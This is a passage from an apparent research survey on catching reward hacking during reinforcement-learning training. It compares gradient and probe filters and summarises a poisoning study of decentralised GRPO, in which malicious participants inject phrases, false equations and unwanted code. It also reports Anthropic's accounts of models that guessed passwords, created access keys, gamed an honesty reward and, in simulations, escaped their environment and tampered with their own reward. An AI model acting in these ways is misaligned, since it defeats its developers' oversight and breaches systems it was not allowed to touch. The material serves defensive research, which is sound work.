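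Wang and colleagues label these as times per response, but this is probably a mistake. At 2.82 minutes per response, a batch of 256 would take 12 hours. If the time instead covers all 730 responses in the test set, each one takes about 0.23 seconds and the batch takes about a minute.

GEOALIGN adds less overhead because it uses hidden states and needs no extra backward pass through the policy. Zhou and colleagues report that it adds about 1% to the time of each training step and uses 300 to 500 MB of additional memory. The number of pairs it compares grows with the square of the group size, from at most 120 for a group of 16 to at most 32,640 for a group of 256. For large groups, they suggest comparing only some of the best responses with some of the worst.

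*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe on a frozen model to filter out rollouts whose reasoning is mostly for show. The design could also help with the drift that Wong and colleagues observed, although the paper does not target reward hacking. The frozen model's activations for a given text never change, so the policy cannot lower the probe's score by changing its own activations, though it can still learn to write different text. The design requires an extra forward pass over each rollout and enough memory to hold the frozen model.

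A trusted reference can also save memory. Shu and colleagues compute one average gradient from their whole validation set. A program can compare rollout gradients with this reference one at a time, discarding each rollout gradient after the comparison. An 8-billion-parameter model then needs about 32 GB for the two gradients in memory, instead of 4.1 TB for the whole batch.

| Method | How it saves resources | Largest model tested |
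|---|---|---|
| Gradient fingerprints | Adapters in five layers, compression to 1,024 values | Qwen3-4B |
| GEOALIGN | Hidden states only | Qwen3-4B |
| Influence on the batch average | Uses the current batch as its own reference | 2.7 billion parameters |
| Projection onto trusted directions | Acts on the total gradient | Qwen2.5-3B |
| GRAFT | Two small adapters, no separate rollout gradients | Qwen3-8B in reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B in supervised training |

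The largest reinforcement-learning test in the table therefore used a model 125 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. At a trillion parameters, the memory and computing requirements are fairly predictable, but it is much less certain that the scores would still separate hacks from honest rollouts.

### Malicious participants who send text

*Hail to the Thief* studies decentralised GRPO, where some participants really can be malicious, as robust federated rules assume. But the participants exchange text instead of gradients, and each one calculates the rewards and updates its own copy of the model. A 1,536-token response takes about 6 KB, while its gradient in an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB.

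Blagoev and colleagues point out that robust aggregation does not directly apply here, because no participant sends a gradient. A recipient could compute a gradient from each response and filter the gradients, but this would bring back the memory problem.

Text alone can do a lot of damage. When 25% of participants were malicious, the phrase "All hail to the thief" spread to almost all of the honest models' responses within 20 rounds. Other attacks put false equations such as "2 + 2 = 5" into mathematical reasoning or inserted unwanted code into programs. Some attacks reached a 100% success rate within 50 rounds.

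Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In one, participants who all use the same model each check whether it could plausibly have generated every token under the agreed sampling settings. This stopped the "All hail to the thief" attack completely but caught only about 20% of the false equations, because a model can write a wrong number with reasonable probability.

The other defence works even if participants use different models. A separate language model checks each response, and any response it flags as malicious gets a reward of zero. In mathematics, this blocked more than 90% of the irrelevant phrases and 95% of the false equations. Blagoev and colleagues could not get it to work for code, because the judge had difficulty assessing programs. They also report that neither defence stopped an attack that sent correct but needlessly long responses, which waste the other participants'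 computing time.

The probability check would not help against ordinary reward hacking. It detects text that the policy would not have written, but the policy writes its own hacks, so they always pass. The judge is more relevant, but its failure on code is a serious limitation because many known reward hacks involve code.

### How Anthropic handles hacks in production

Anthropic's published accounts describe measures that act on whole environments and checkpoints, not on individual gradients. For example, some of the computer-use tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 showed a login screen but gave the model no password. According to Anthropic, these tasks rewarded rollouts that guessed common passwords or, in more extreme cases, created new access keys.

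Staff discovered the problem by reading transcripts. Automated monitoring is difficult in these environments because there are many ways to reach the same result on a realistic desktop, and it is often unclear whether an unusual action counts as a hack. Anthropic then audited every computer-use environment in the training mix. About half rewarded hacking or left an accessible way to do it, and the company temporarily removed them from future training runs. It also added environments designed to discourage hacking.

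A gradient filter could not have fixed a login task that had no legitimate solution. If the filter removed every rollout that got past the login screen illegitimately, only failures would remain, and the policy would learn nothing from the task.

Low hack rates in one kind of environment are also weak evidence of low rates in another. Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in about 0.06% of the coding episodes but showed behaviour resembling reward hacking in around 15% of rollouts on new computer-use tasks.

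Anthropic had tested its environments for loopholes before using them, but the older models it tested with could not find some of the hacks. It also had not rechecked old environments after improving the tests. It has since found that weaker models can discover more of these hacks if they get much more computing time and suitable instructions. This helps any developer, because the model most likely to find a loophole is usually the one still in training.

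When a policy has already learned a hack, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments before resuming training, since otherwise the model could have learned the same behaviour again.

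To see what these precautions prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public models misbehaved as badly. Missing a few hackable environments could therefore be harmful if the policy trains on them heavily.

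Human review can also fail. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Counting flags by environment would give reviewers much stronger evidence than individual flags. Suppose the overall hack rate is 0.1%, but all the hacks come from 1% of environments, where 10% of rollouts hack. With the 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate from earlier, a clean environment produces about 50 flags per 1,000 rollouts, with a standard deviation of about 7, while a hackable one produces about 140. The hackable environments therefore stand out clearly, even though fewer than 2% of all flags are correct. False-alarm rates may differ between environments, so a developer should first measure them on rollouts that people have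 checked.
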